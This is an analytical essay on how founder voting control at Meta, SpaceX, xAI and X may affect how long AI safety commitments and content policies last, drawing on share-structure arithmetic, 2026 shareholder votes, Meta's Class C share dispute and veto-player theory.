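# Founder voting control and sudden policy reversals at AI developers

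## The question and how to judge a reversal

Meta, X and xAI are American technology companies that build AI systems or offer them to the public, and one person controls each of them. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which he founded as Facebook. Elon Musk controls X and xAI through SpaceX, the rocket company that owns both. Each man controls more than half of the shareholder votes in his company, so he can choose its directors and replace any who want to overrule him.

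These companies also publish rules about what users may post, what a chatbot may say or draw, and how to test a new model before release. Some of those rules have changed abruptly. Meta rewrote its speech rules in January 2025, and xAI loosened and later restored its limits on sexual images. Critics link such changes to founders' voting control. If they are right, a safety promise from a company whose head cannot be removed may be worth less than the same promise from a company whose board can dismiss its chief executive. Their claim is hard to establish, partly because people use words like "promise" and "sudden" loosely.

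### The companies and who controls them

Meta runs Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. In September 2026 it released Muse, an assistant that *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026) describes as able to work across apps and continue tasks in the background. X, formerly Twitter, is a social network. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (SpaceX, 2026), a preliminary prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing, also presents X as a source of data and a distribution channel for SpaceX's AI. xAI makes Grok, a family of language models and the chatbot that runs on them, and Imagine, which generates images and video.

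xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI that July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, and in October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. It was plain xAI when it made most of the decisions at issue.

Control of this kind usually rests on dual-class shares. Most listed American companies give each share one vote. In a dual-class structure, one class of shares carries more votes than another, most commonly ten times as many, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dual Class Stock* (2021), a briefing for members of the US Congress. The extra votes typically go to founders and managers. The usual justification is that leaders can then pursue long-term aims without a challenge from shareholders who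 want quick gains. *Supervoters and Stocks*, an investor guide from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, gives this reason along with defence against hostile takeovers. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found unequal voting rights at about 10% of companies that went public in the United States in 2000 and about 35% in 2025, with the recent growth concentrated in founder-led technology firms.

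With dual-class shares, a person's voting power, or share of all shareholder votes, can differ from their share of ownership. Musk had 85.1% of the voting power at SpaceX when it filed to go public in May 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Meta warns investors in a risk disclosure, reproduced by TipRanks, that Zuckerberg can vote a majority of its stock.

A controlling founder is a founder or owner whose votes alone decide who sits on the board, so that no one inside the company can remove that person. (The definition includes owners because Musk bought Twitter rather than starting it.) At SpaceX, only the holders of the stronger shares can remove Musk from the board or from the top jobs, and Musk controls those shares. He can therefore lose his post only by voting against himself, as critics of the listing wrote in a letter covered by Fortune (2026).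 Nasdaq classifies such a company as a controlled company and exempts it from some governance requirements, and SpaceX told investors that it intended to use the exemptions.

### Policies, commitments and reversals

A policy is a rule that a company has now. A commitment is a public statement that the company will or will not do something in the future. Companies often change their policies, but dropping a commitment also lets down anyone who relied on it, such as a user who handed over data or a regulator who held off from writing a law.

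Many of the most important commitments in AI are in safety frameworks, the documents developers publish on how they will test for and limit severe risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers, scoring each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores apply only to the text as it stood at the time, so a company can score well and withdraw its framework a month later.

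A key part of these frameworks is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an if-then commitment, in which a company says it will take a stated step if a model reaches a stated level of capability. For instance, a developer might write that if a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company will withhold it until its safeguards pass a test. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold. If a company tightens its controls the week after such a result, the change may look sudden and erratic to outsiders even though the company is doing what it said it would do.

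Where a policy ends and a commitment begins depends on wording. The codebook of *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, casts a wide net. A sentence counts as a commitment if the company is its grammatical subject and the verb is "will", "must" or "intend", and also if the verb is "may", "could" or "consider". Statements of present practice count too. That suits researchers who want to catch every change of wording, but it is too generous for deciding whether a company broke its word. Take three versions of one sentence:

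- "We may invite outside experts to test our models" leaves nothing to break.
- "We invite outside experts to test our models" is a policy, though plenty of readers will hear a promise in it.
- "We will invite outside experts to test our models" is a commitment.

Verbs such as "aim" and "intend" fall in between. A company that misses an aim has not broken a promise, but it has reversed its position if it publicly abandons the aim.

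A reversal is a change that ends or contradicts an earlier policy or commitment, whether the change loosens or tightens the rules. Tightening counts because a list of loosenings alone would be a list of changes that safety advocates dislike. Extending a rule to a new product or explaining it at greater length is not a reversal. A company can also reverse a commitment by no longer acting on it, even if the promise stays unchanged on its website.

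### Three separate claims

People who worry about founder control tend to say it makes companies erratic. That can mean that controlling founders reverse policies more often than other leaders, give less notice of reversals, or deliberate less before them. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Testing the claim about frequency requires counting reversals relative to the number of commitments each company has made, since a company with more commitments has more to abandon. The comparison also has to include similar companies without a controlling founder over the same years. Well-known cases are not a fair sample, because reporters follow Musk and Zuckerberg more closely than they follow most executives. Company announcements are also incomplete, as *Silent Revision* focuses on changes that developers had not disclosed. A founder's share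 of the votes is usually much the same when a company makes a promise and when it drops it, so control alone cannot explain the timing of a reversal.

Notice, the gap between the day people learn of a change and the day it takes effect, is easier to measure because both dates are often public. But different people may learn of the change on different days. A company may brief a regulator a month ahead and tell its own moderators on the morning it takes effect.

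Deliberation means consultation, risk review or recorded debate before a decision, by people who are free to object. That freedom matters at a founder-controlled company, where subordinates who already know what the founder wants may hold a minuted meeting without debating the decision. Outsiders can see little of this process, and the length of notice is poor evidence of how much deliberation took place. Executives can argue over a change in private for six months before announcing it overnight. A founder can also make a decision alone in an afternoon and then give users sixty days to prepare.

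None of the three claims settles whether a change was good. A company can deliberate for months, hear every objection and still break a promise. It can also discover that its chatbot is helping people to hurt themselves and stop this the next day with almost no consultation, and few people would want it to wait. Adams and Ferreira make a related point that some founders with a vision for their company are mistaken, and an arrangement that protects founders who are right protects these founders too.

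Finance research doesn't settle how to judge a reversal either. Adams and Ferreira first surveyed the evidence on unequal voting rights in 2008 and called it inconclusive. Almost twenty years later, they still find it inconclusive on whether dual-class shares raise or lower a company's value, and they find no evidence that chief executives at dual-class firms stay in office longer. Even clear results on these questions would be of limited use here, because a company can break a promise to its users without affecting its value or its chief executive's tenure.

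### Five questions for each case

1. What had the company promised? The exact words and their date come first, since a later summary often turns an "intend" into a "will". If the commitment had a condition, the next thing to check is whether the condition came about.

2. Who decided? Voting power shows who could have decided, which is a different matter. Controlling founders delegate like everyone else, and staff sometimes change a product because they guess what the founder would like.

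3. How long did the decision take, and whom did the company consult? The clock starts when someone first proposed the change, which is rarely the day the public heard of it. Among the people consulted, those who could object without fear for their jobs count for most.

4. Which direction did the change go? For a content rule, looser means that the company permits more. For a safety framework it means fewer tests, higher thresholds or weaker consequences, and one revision can move both ways. The codebook of *Silent Revision* puts the scope of testing in one category and the action that a bad result obliges in another, which is useful here: a developer that adds three tests and deletes the duty to act on them has published a longer document and a weaker one.

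5. How long did the new policy last? A rule that the company drops again within weeks suggests that nobody had thought it through, or that outside pressure worked. Recent changes are hard to score. A policy from October 2026 that still stands in early December has survived for about two months, which is little evidence of durability.

### How good the evidence is

The answers rest on four grades of evidence. The best evidence of who decided is usually a leader's own public statement. A leader who writes "I made this call" has little reason to claim responsibility falsely if the decision was unpopular. The same statement is much weaker evidence of motive, because leaders explain themselves in ways that flatter them. Some also claim credit for work their staff had already started.

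Court documents are a better source on process, since litigation can force a company to hand over emails it never meant to publish. An internal email or sworn testimony is evidence, whereas a complaint is one side's account of what it hopes to prove. Lawyers also choose which emails to quote.

Much of what outsiders know about how these companies deliberate comes from reporters quoting unnamed staff. Readers cannot check these accounts, and the employees who talk to reporters are often the ones who lost the argument. An account is more credible if two newsrooms report it from separate sources, and less credible if the company denies it in detail.

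Timing is the weakest evidence that a founder ordered a reversal. If a founder complains about a product on Monday and the product changes on Thursday, the founder may have ordered the change. Staff may also have acted on the complaint without being asked, or the change may have been planned before the complaint.

### An invented example

Suppose a company called Pellworth runs a chatbot, and its founder holds 58% of the votes. In March, Pellworth publishes a commitment that the chatbot will not suggest doses of prescription drugs until outside doctors have tested it. On 28 May, the founder complains online that the chatbot is "useless on medicine". On 4 June, the chatbot begins to suggest doses, although no test has been done. That evening the founder posts, "I told them to switch it on." Two unnamed employees tell a newspaper that Pellworth's medical safety team learned of the change from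 the post. On 20 June, after protests from doctors, Pellworth switches the feature off. A year later, an email disclosed in a lawsuit shows that product managers had debated the change since early April and that two of them had objected.

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What had Pellworth promised? | No doses until outside doctors had tested the chatbot | The published commitment |
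| Who decided? | The founder | The founder's own statement |
| How long did it take, and who had a say? | About two months of debate among product managers; none with the medical safety team | Court document for the debate, unnamed staff for the gap |
| Which direction? | Looser | The chatbot's answers before and after 4 June |
| How long did it last? | 16 days | The dates of the two changes |

Pellworth broke a commitment and gave the public no notice. Managers argued about the change for weeks, but the people who knew most about the danger had no part in the discussion. The case adds one to the count of reversals by controlling founders, but that count means little until someone also counts reversals at companies whose boards can dismiss the chief executive.

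The email also shows that Pellworth's managers had been arguing about the change since April. Before it came out, anyone going by the dates would have concluded that the founder's complaint of 28 May prompted the change.

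## How share structures keep a founder beyond removal

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and casts about 61% of its shareholder votes. Meta's Class A shares, which trade on the Nasdaq exchange, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares, which make up most of his holding, carry ten. At a company built this way, a shareholder's voting power is:

(Class A shares held + 10 × Class B shares held) ÷ (all Class A shares + 10 × all Class B shares)

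Gerut (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of Meta's shares and controls 60.6% of the votes. Suppose Meta had only 100 shares, and Zuckerberg's 13.4 were all Class B, with ten votes each, while everyone else's were Class A, with one vote each. He would have 134 votes and the other shareholders would have 86.6, giving him 60.7% of the total.

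A founder can hold a majority of the votes with just over one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%. Let f be the fraction of all shares that the founder holds, all of them Class B with ten votes each, while everyone else holds Class A with one vote each. The founder has a majority if 10f is greater than 1 − f, which is true when f is greater than 1/11. Zuckerberg could therefore sell nearly a third of his shares and still outvote all the other shareholders combined.

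Zuckerberg could lose his majority by selling shares or through dilution. When he sells a Class B share, it becomes a Class A share, so he gives up ten votes and the buyer gets one. Dilution happens when Meta issues new Class A shares to pay staff, buy companies or raise money, because each new share adds to the total number of votes. For years Meta offset this by buying back Class A shares, which helped raise Zuckerberg's voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to its present level. By October 2026 it had bought back none for four quarters because it wanted the cash for AI. He was still far from losing control. Gerut reports, citing a company filing, that Meta could have raised about $700 billion in new equity before he lost his majority.

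### How outside shareholders voted in 2026

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 1,758,006,749 Class A shares and 342,307,492 Class B shares as present or represented at its annual meeting on 27 May 2026. At ten votes each, the Class B shares carried 3.42 billion of the 5.18 billion votes present. Meta reported that 92.19% of all votes were present, so the full total was about 5.62 billion, and the Class B shares at the meeting carried about 61% of that total.

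Two of that day's ten shareholder proposals were about the voting system. One was to give every share an equal vote, and the other was to have Meta publish voting results separately for each class of shares. Both failed. Because Meta does not publish results by class, people can only estimate how outside shareholders voted.

The estimate assumes that holders of all Class B shares at the meeting voted against each proposal, as the board recommended. Meta counted 3,647,675,248 votes against equal voting. Subtracting the 3,423,074,920 Class B votes leaves about 225 million votes against from outside holders, compared with 1.31 billion in favour, so about 85% of outside votes backed equal voting. The same calculation gives about 65% support for disclosure by class.

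The assumption is fairly safe. Class A holders cast at most 1.55 billion votes on the equal-voting proposal, so more than two billion of the votes against it must have come from Class B. Zuckerberg's voting power is almost as large as that of all the Class B shares present, so the assumption is little more than that he voted with his own board. The same method works for the other proposals. The percentages below exclude abstentions and shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions.

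| Proposal | Support among all votes | Estimated support among outside votes |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27% | 87% |
| Equal votes for every share | 26% | 85% |
| Voting results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |
| Report on linking executive pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |

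Zuckerberg's votes defeated the first three proposals, but the last three, which bear most directly on AI and safety, would have failed even without his votes. Although outside investors want more say over how Meta is run, most of them did not vote for more scrutiny of its AI in 2026. Ending founder control would give these investors power, but they might not use it to hold Meta to its safety promises.

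On the same assumption, about 79% of outside votes supported Zuckerberg's re-election as a director. Outside holders withheld more than half of their votes from John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, but he kept his seat because the Class B votes were enough to re-elect him.

In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board opposes equal voting with the usual argument about long-term focus, and adds that independent directors look after other shareholders. It also opposed disclosure by class, arguing that Meta's filings already disclose enough about ownership. Investors who want equal votes point to the company's record. Their appeal, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, appears on the website of the PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations. It cites a $190 million settlement over privacy, a share price fall in October 2025 that wiped out $214 billion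 of market value, and the way Meta changed its content rules that year. A large fall in the share price is weak evidence about governance by itself, since companies with ordinary shares have such falls too.

Even if a proposal had passed, changing the share structure would still have meant negotiating with the controlling shareholder, as Boardroom Alpha, a service that analyses company filings, notes in its summary of the dispute. Zuckerberg would have had to agree to give up his own voting majority.

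### How Musk came to control X and xAI

Zuckerberg has had extra votes since before Meta went public. Elon Musk gained control of X, then called Twitter, by buying it in 2022. Twitter was a listed company with one vote per share and no controlling founder, and its shareholders agreed to the sale. Musk took it private, which ended the annual elections in which public investors chose its directors. In 2023 he founded xAI as a separate private company. xAI later bought X, and SpaceX then bought xAI.

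Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in those two later deals. The deals changed which company owned Grok and the social network but gave nobody authority over him.

Musk held 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX before its flotation. Selling shares to new investors lowers that percentage, but slowly. If the new shares added 5% to the total number of votes, Musk would still have 81%. His share would fall to half only if the new investors received votes equal to about 70% of the total before the sale.

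SpaceX's Class B holders have the right to elect most of the directors. Even if Musk's share of the total vote fell below half, he would still choose most of the board for as long as he held most of the Class B shares. Zuckerberg's position is slightly weaker on paper. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him as chief executive, although he could then replace them at the next annual election. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, because only the Class B holders can remove him.

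Nasdaq exempts controlled companies such as SpaceX from its rules on having a majority of independent directors and on leaving pay and nominations to independent committees. Meta is also a controlled company because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, yet it described eleven of its twelve nominees in 2026 as independent. All twelve stood for election that May, and Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat any of them. Nasdaq's test of independence is mainly whether a director works for the company or has significant business ties to it, so a director can pass and still owe the seat to the founder.

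### What shareholder votes decide

Shareholders elect directors, approve changes to the company's charter (its founding legal document) and vote on a few other matters, such as share plans for staff. They do not vote on product policies, such as what people may post on Facebook or what images Grok may generate. The AI proposals at Meta's meeting were requests for reports and assessments, and none would have changed a product directly.

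Management sets content policy, so any chief executive can change it quickly, with or without a controlling stake. Voting power matters more for what can happen afterwards. If the change drives away advertisers or embarrasses the company, an ordinary chief executive has to explain it to directors who can fire them, and those directors answer to shareholders who can replace the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg is the chief executive, the chairman and the shareholder whose votes decide who sits on the board.

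The practical effect of this protection depends on whether a board would ever dismiss a chief executive over a content rule or a dropped safety promise. Many directors would not, particularly in a profitable year. The threat of dismissal may still make a chief executive more careful, but that effect is hard to observe from outside. A founder who is safe from dismissal can also keep an unpopular promise that a less secure leader would drop. A founder with a majority of votes is still subject to regulators and the courts.

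Even with a majority of the votes, Zuckerberg cannot amend Meta's charter unless the board first adopts the amendment. When he needed an amendment in 2026, three directors had to bargain with him while he held enough votes to remove them from the board.

### The bargain over Class C shares

In late 2025 Meta concluded that it needed outside money to pay for AI. Around the same time, campaigners in California proposed a one-off tax of 5% on the net worth of the state's billionaires, which went on the ballot for 3 November 2026 as Proposition 40. Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, put Zuckerberg's possible bill at $12 billion. Issuing Class A shares to raise money would dilute his voting power, and selling his Class B shares to pay the tax would convert them to Class A. A new class of non-voting shares, Class C, would solve both problems.

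A special committee of the board negotiated the terms. Its members were Robert Kimmitt, the board's lead independent director; Charles Songhurst, a technology investor who used to work at Microsoft; and Tony Xu, who runs the delivery company DoorDash. Xu disclosed a friendship with Zuckerberg and told the committee it would not affect his judgement.

Zuckerberg opened the talks in August with a high request of 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package, according to a shareholder complaint that Dina (2026) describes in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*. The complaint draws on Meta's own account of the talks. After a dividend of that size, 20 of every 21 shares Zuckerberg held would have carried no votes. If he had been free to sell all of those, he could have cut his stake from 13.4% of the company to about 0.6% without losing any votes.

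The committee called the request "excessive". It offered a much narrower dividend, payable only if Proposition 40 became law and Zuckerberg owed the tax, and only large enough to cover it. He objected that he did not want another long negotiation each time another government proposed a similar tax. On 26 August, according to the filing quoted by Gioino, he also questioned why the committee should care about preserving the ratio between his votes and his ownership. He argued that founders elsewhere had kept control with small stakes.

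Where he lived became part of the bargaining. In July the committee had said it was "crucial" for him to stay close to Meta's managers and to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. On 6 September he told the committee that he would need to start taking steps by mid-September to become a resident of another state by mid-October. Gerut reports that at one point the committee members discussed resigning if the two sides could not agree.

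They settled on these terms:

- Every shareholder receives one Class C share for each share already held.
- Zuckerberg may sell 20% of his new shares at once, for any reason. Class C would make up half of his economic stake, so this is 10% of the whole.
- He may sell the other 80% only if he also sells or converts an equal number of voting shares.
- He stays in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years, with some exceptions.
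- Later dividends of Class C shares depend on Meta reaching share price targets, which the company calls "extraordinary", and on other conditions.

The committee won concessions. He gets one new share for each old share instead of 20, and most of the new shares are tied to his votes, which stops him from selling nearly everything while keeping control. He could reduce his stake from 13.4% of the company to about 12% without losing any votes, whereas the opening request might have let him go below 1%. He also got no pay package. But the final deal is better for him than the committee's August offer, which would have given him nothing unless the tax passed. The final deal applies whether or not the tax passes, and it allows for more Class C shares later. It also removes the old limit on fundraising, since Meta can sell any number of non-voting shares without reducing his majority.

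The directors deliberated seriously. They objected, made a counter-offer and considered walking out. However, the dated record of this was written by Meta itself, in a filing that its lawyers must have expected shareholders to read with a lawsuit in mind. The committee also had a power it would lack in most policy disputes, because Zuckerberg needed the board's approval to change the charter but doesn't need it to change what users may post.

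Meta's *Information Statement* (2026) records that seven holding companies tied to Zuckerberg, with 56.1% of the votes, approved the new charter in writing on 20 October. No other shareholder approval was necessary. Meta announced the plan the next day and told the other shareholders that it would hold no meeting and did not want their proxies.

### The lawsuit

Two pension and benefit funds of a steamfitters' union and two individual investors sued on 27 October in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over companies incorporated there. They accuse Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder and all twelve directors of approving unfair terms. They say he "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any new voting shares and to leave California. They call the threat to leave empty because the tax would apply to anyone who lived in the state on 1 January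 2026. They also say that the committee was not independent of him, and that Xu had given at least $2 million to a political group fighting the tax. They estimate that he could sell about $23.8 billion of stock immediately.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Meta replies that its board approved the plan unanimously, on the recommendation of a committee of independent directors, and that it will "vigorously defend against these claims". It also argued in its filing that the new shares benefit all Meta shareholders by letting the company raise money and pay staff without diluting existing votes. The shares do protect all existing votes, but this benefits a founder with a majority much more than an outside holder with a thousandth of a per cent.

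A case decided shortly before Meta announced its plan may help the plaintiffs, because it shows that a committee's approval may not be enough to get a plan to preserve founder control past a judge. On 16 October the same court stopped Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, from carrying out a restructuring meant to preserve its co-founders' voting control. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the court found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove a special committee had acted to appease the founders instead of serving the company. The finding is preliminary and concerns a different committee. The court has since allowed Cloudflare to seek an immediate review, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*.

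Meta wanted a full trial before the new shares were due on 19 January 2027. The court refused on 4 November and set a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan temporarily (Law360, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). Two weeks later Meta changed course and agreed in a court filing to issue no Class C shares during the litigation. By then the case combined ten suits, with a trial set for April 2027 (Scott, 2026, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power*). The shareholders who had no vote on the plan have delayed it by at least three months. The new charter still takes effect on 19 January (Dobler, 2026, *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*), creating a third class of stock with no shares issued.

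## Why one person's control could shorten or lengthen a policy's life

In political science, a veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Meta's charter has at least two, Zuckerberg and the board, as the bargain over Class C shares showed. Its content rules may have only one.

Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied how governments can make promises that people will rely on. Much of their work suggests that a promise is weaker when one person can change it alone. But a founder with voting control who wants to keep a promise can protect it from investors and managers who want to drop it, so control could make some promises last longer.

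### How veto players slow down change

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used veto players to compare how easily different systems of government can change policy. For example, politicians might be setting a defence budget and a social security budget. Each has a favourite pair of budgets and will accept any pair closer to it than the present one. On a chart with one budget on each axis, the pairs a politician would accept fill a circle around the favourite. If two politicians must both agree, each is a veto player, and only the pairs inside both circles can replace the present budgets. Tsebelis calls the set of changes that could win approval the winset, and policy is more stable when the winset is smaller.

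Adding a veto player either shrinks the set of policies that could replace the current one or leaves it unchanged. The set also shrinks as the players' preferred policies move further apart. Disagreement within a committee enlarges the set because a proposal can win a majority in more ways, so a split safety committee is a weaker obstacle to change than a united one.

A new veto player who wants exactly what an existing one wants makes a policy no harder to change, because both would accept the same changes. A founder could set up three review committees and fill them with like-minded people, and the company's promises would be no safer. Outsiders may struggle to tell such committees from independent ones. Adams and Ferreira found that dual-class firms have more founders as directors and chief executives, but that their boards are otherwise much like those of other firms.

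Tsebelis points out that when one person decides policy, it changes whenever that person's preferences change. With several veto players, a policy may stay in place even if one of them completely changes their mind, because the others prefer it to anything that person now wants.

### Why a good promise becomes tempting to break

Veto players matter only if someone later wants to break a policy promise. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even well-informed policymakers whose aims never change can end up wanting to break one.

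One of their examples is a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to refuse to pay for flood defences there. But people know that once houses stand on the plain, the government will find it best to protect them, so they build, and the government puts up the dams. By choosing the best action at each point, the government gets the result it wanted to avoid. Patents create a similar temptation. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, the public would gain more if everyone could copy it.

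The mathematics comes down to one missing term. Suppose there are two periods, and policymakers choose a policy in the second. By then they can treat what people did in the first as fixed. The best plan made at the outset would also have counted:

(effect of the later policy on people's earlier choices) × (value of those earlier choices)

The later policy can affect earlier choices because people act on what they expect. If either factor is zero, the policymakers will still want to carry out the original plan when the time comes. Otherwise they will usually want to depart from it.

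Suppose a chatbot company promises never to train its models on private conversations, and users write more freely as a result. A year later, the company has those conversations. Breaking the promise would make users more guarded in future, and a far-sighted company would take that into account. But it would have no reason to consider the benefit it had already gained from their trust. Kydland and Prescott stress that even far-sighted decision makers face this problem, because nothing makes them consider how expectations about them shaped what people did earlier.

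Any company can face this temptation, whoever controls it. Control affects who could stop the company from giving in.

### What the English Crown gained from limits

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, write that a ruler can make a promise believable by building a reputation for keeping agreements or by accepting rules that leave no room to break them. They write that relying on reputation has very seldom worked. A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay his debts, but a king who may lose his throne in a war cares much less about future loans.

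The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, were bad borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year ended he paid the interest, refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II and strengthened Parliament, the Crown could no longer change its agreements without the assent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth to lose. Lenders responded by offering the Crown far more money. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the borrowing helped pay for a war with France. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

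Similarly, if users or regulators doubt a founder's safety promise, the founder could give an independent body a veto over changes to it. The founder would lose some freedom but might gain trust that personal assurances could not earn.

The English evidence is more mixed than the totals suggest. The government was still paying 14% interest in March 1694, more than five years after the revolution. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, found that the government's credibility after the revolution depended on which party controlled Parliament and the ministries. Most members of Parliament were landowners, who could have gained from a default because it would have allowed lower land taxes. Lenders were safer when the Whigs were in power, because lenders were part of the Whig coalition and Whig leaders could make members vote together. In France, one 1715 proposal to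 limit the monarchy was meant to make it easier to repudiate the debt.

Stasavage concludes that promises are more credible on average when more people or groups can veto a policy change, but that having more vetoes is neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility. For example, a veto held by an AI company's sales department would do little to make a safety promise more credible.

### A model of a policy's expected life

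A simple model shows how much the number of veto players could matter. Suppose people propose to change a policy r times a year. A change needs the approval of k veto players, who decide independently, and each approves a proposal with probability p. All of them approve with probability p^k, so successful changes come at an average rate of r × p^k a year. The policy's expected life in years is:

1 ÷ (r × p^k)

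If changes to a policy are proposed twice a year and each veto player has an even chance of approving each one, a policy with one veto player lasts one year on average. With three who decide independently, it lasts four years, because all three approve only one proposal in eight. If two of the three always follow the founder, the average falls back to one year.

Partial deference also weakens the check on the founder considerably. Suppose each of the other two follows the founder half the time and otherwise decides independently, with a 50% chance of approving a change. When the founder approves a change, each of them then has a 75% chance of approving it.

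| Whose approval a change needs | Expected life |
|---|---|
| The founder's alone | 1 year |
| The founder's and two independent people's | 4 years |
| The founder's and that of two people who defer half the time | 1.8 years |
| The founder's and that of two people who always defer | 1 year |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured r or p at Meta or SpaceX. But the model shows that the number of people who must approve a change can matter less than how free they are to refuse.

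These lives are averages, and actual lives vary widely. If proposals arrive at random times, a policy with an expected life of one year has about an 85% chance of surviving its first two months, and one with an expected life of ten years has about a 98% chance. An observer who sees a policy survive two months therefore learns little about which kind it is.

### The case for a founder nobody can dismiss

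By the same formula, a promise can last longer under founder control. Suppose the founder cares about the promise and would approve only 5% of proposals to change it. With two proposals a year and no other veto player, the promise's expected life is ten years. The founder would need to reject only seven out of eight proposals to match the four years expected with three independent people.

A hired chief executive may care just as much about the promise but be easier to replace. Investors might want to drop a promise because it is expensive, for instance if the company is holding back a finished model until its safety tests are complete while a rival sells one. Suppose they would replace the chief executive once every five years on average, and the successor would approve half of all proposals to drop the promise. Its expected life would fall from ten years to four. A founder with a majority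 of the votes does not face that risk of being replaced.

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the legal scholars Goshen and Hamdani defend control on similar grounds. They argue that founders want control so that they can finish a plan they believe in even if investors lose faith in it. Investors often cannot tell whether poor results come from bad luck, a temporary setback or a bad manager, so they may stop a good plan too early.

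Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and wanted to start selling at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design. The investors eventually shut the company down. The same dispute arose at his second company, where the investors replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed the company Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. At his third, the Ford Motor Company, Ford insisted on keeping control and built one of the great business successes. The story shows why founders value control, but it does not show that they are always right, since, as Goshen and Hamdani note, Cadillac did well too.

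Their argument is about business strategy, and only part of it applies to public promises. By a founder's vision they mean a plan that the founder expects to earn above-market returns, which all shareholders would share in proportion to their holdings. A safety promise fits this definition if the founder thinks trust will eventually increase returns, but not if the founder keeps the promise out of conscience and expects to lose money. Their basic case also assumes a founder who holds most of the company's equity as well as most of its votes. Zuckerberg owns only about 13% of Meta, so he bears a small part of the cost of his mistakes, but also a small part of the cost of keeping an expensive promise.

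Investors may be right to want a founder's plan stopped. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder may pursue a costly and fanciful vision that adds to the founder's personal impact and exposes the company to excessive risk. It also warns that some outside investors, namely hedge funds, have reasons to push companies into gambles because they earn large fees from high returns. Giving investors more power would therefore not necessarily lead to more careful decisions.

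Musk has argued for limited voting power at Tesla, the carmaker he runs, through dual-class shares that would give him at least 25% of the votes. He threatened to build AI and robotics products elsewhere if he could not get that much influence. According to *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk* (Gould and Ludlow, 2026), he said in 2024 that this share of the votes would not let him control the company "even if I go bonkers". His argument implies that other shareholders need some protection against the founder's judgement. With a quarter of the votes he would be hard to ignore, but the other shareholders could still outvote him. At SpaceX he holds far more than half of the votes, so shareholders there lack that protection.

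The ten-year figure also depends on the founder staying attached to the policy. If that attachment fades after five years on average, and the founder then approves half of all proposals, the policy's expected life falls to four years, the same as under a chief executive whom investors can replace. Users can find out whether the board could remove a founder, but they can't know what the founder will want in three years.

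A company could try to discourage its founder from reversing a policy by tying the founder's extra votes to keeping it. Board Agenda's *Can dual-class shares help to curb greenhouse gases* (2023) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Alessio Pacces to link extra votes to carbon targets. Controlling shareholders who met their targets would keep their extra votes permanently, and those who missed them would go back to one vote per share. An AI company could do the same with a safety promise if outsiders could measure whether the company had kept it. However, a founder who passed the test would then have permanent control and would no longer risk losing votes by breaking the next promise.

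### What the model leaves out

The formula applies to harmful policies as well as valuable ones, so one person's control can make either easier to undo. Suppose a chatbot is giving dangerous advice and staff propose a fix every week, with an even chance of approval from each veto player. Approval would take an average of two weeks with a single decision maker and eight weeks with three independent ones. Tsebelis takes no side on whether stability is good, since people who dislike the present policy will want a system that can change it quickly.

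Political scientists often assume that more veto players make a government better at keeping commitments and worse at adapting, though *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* treats this as a claim that needs examining. A company can avoid part of this trade-off by requiring extra approval only for changes that loosen a rule. One person could then approve a fix to the chatbot, but removing the fix would still require three people to agree.

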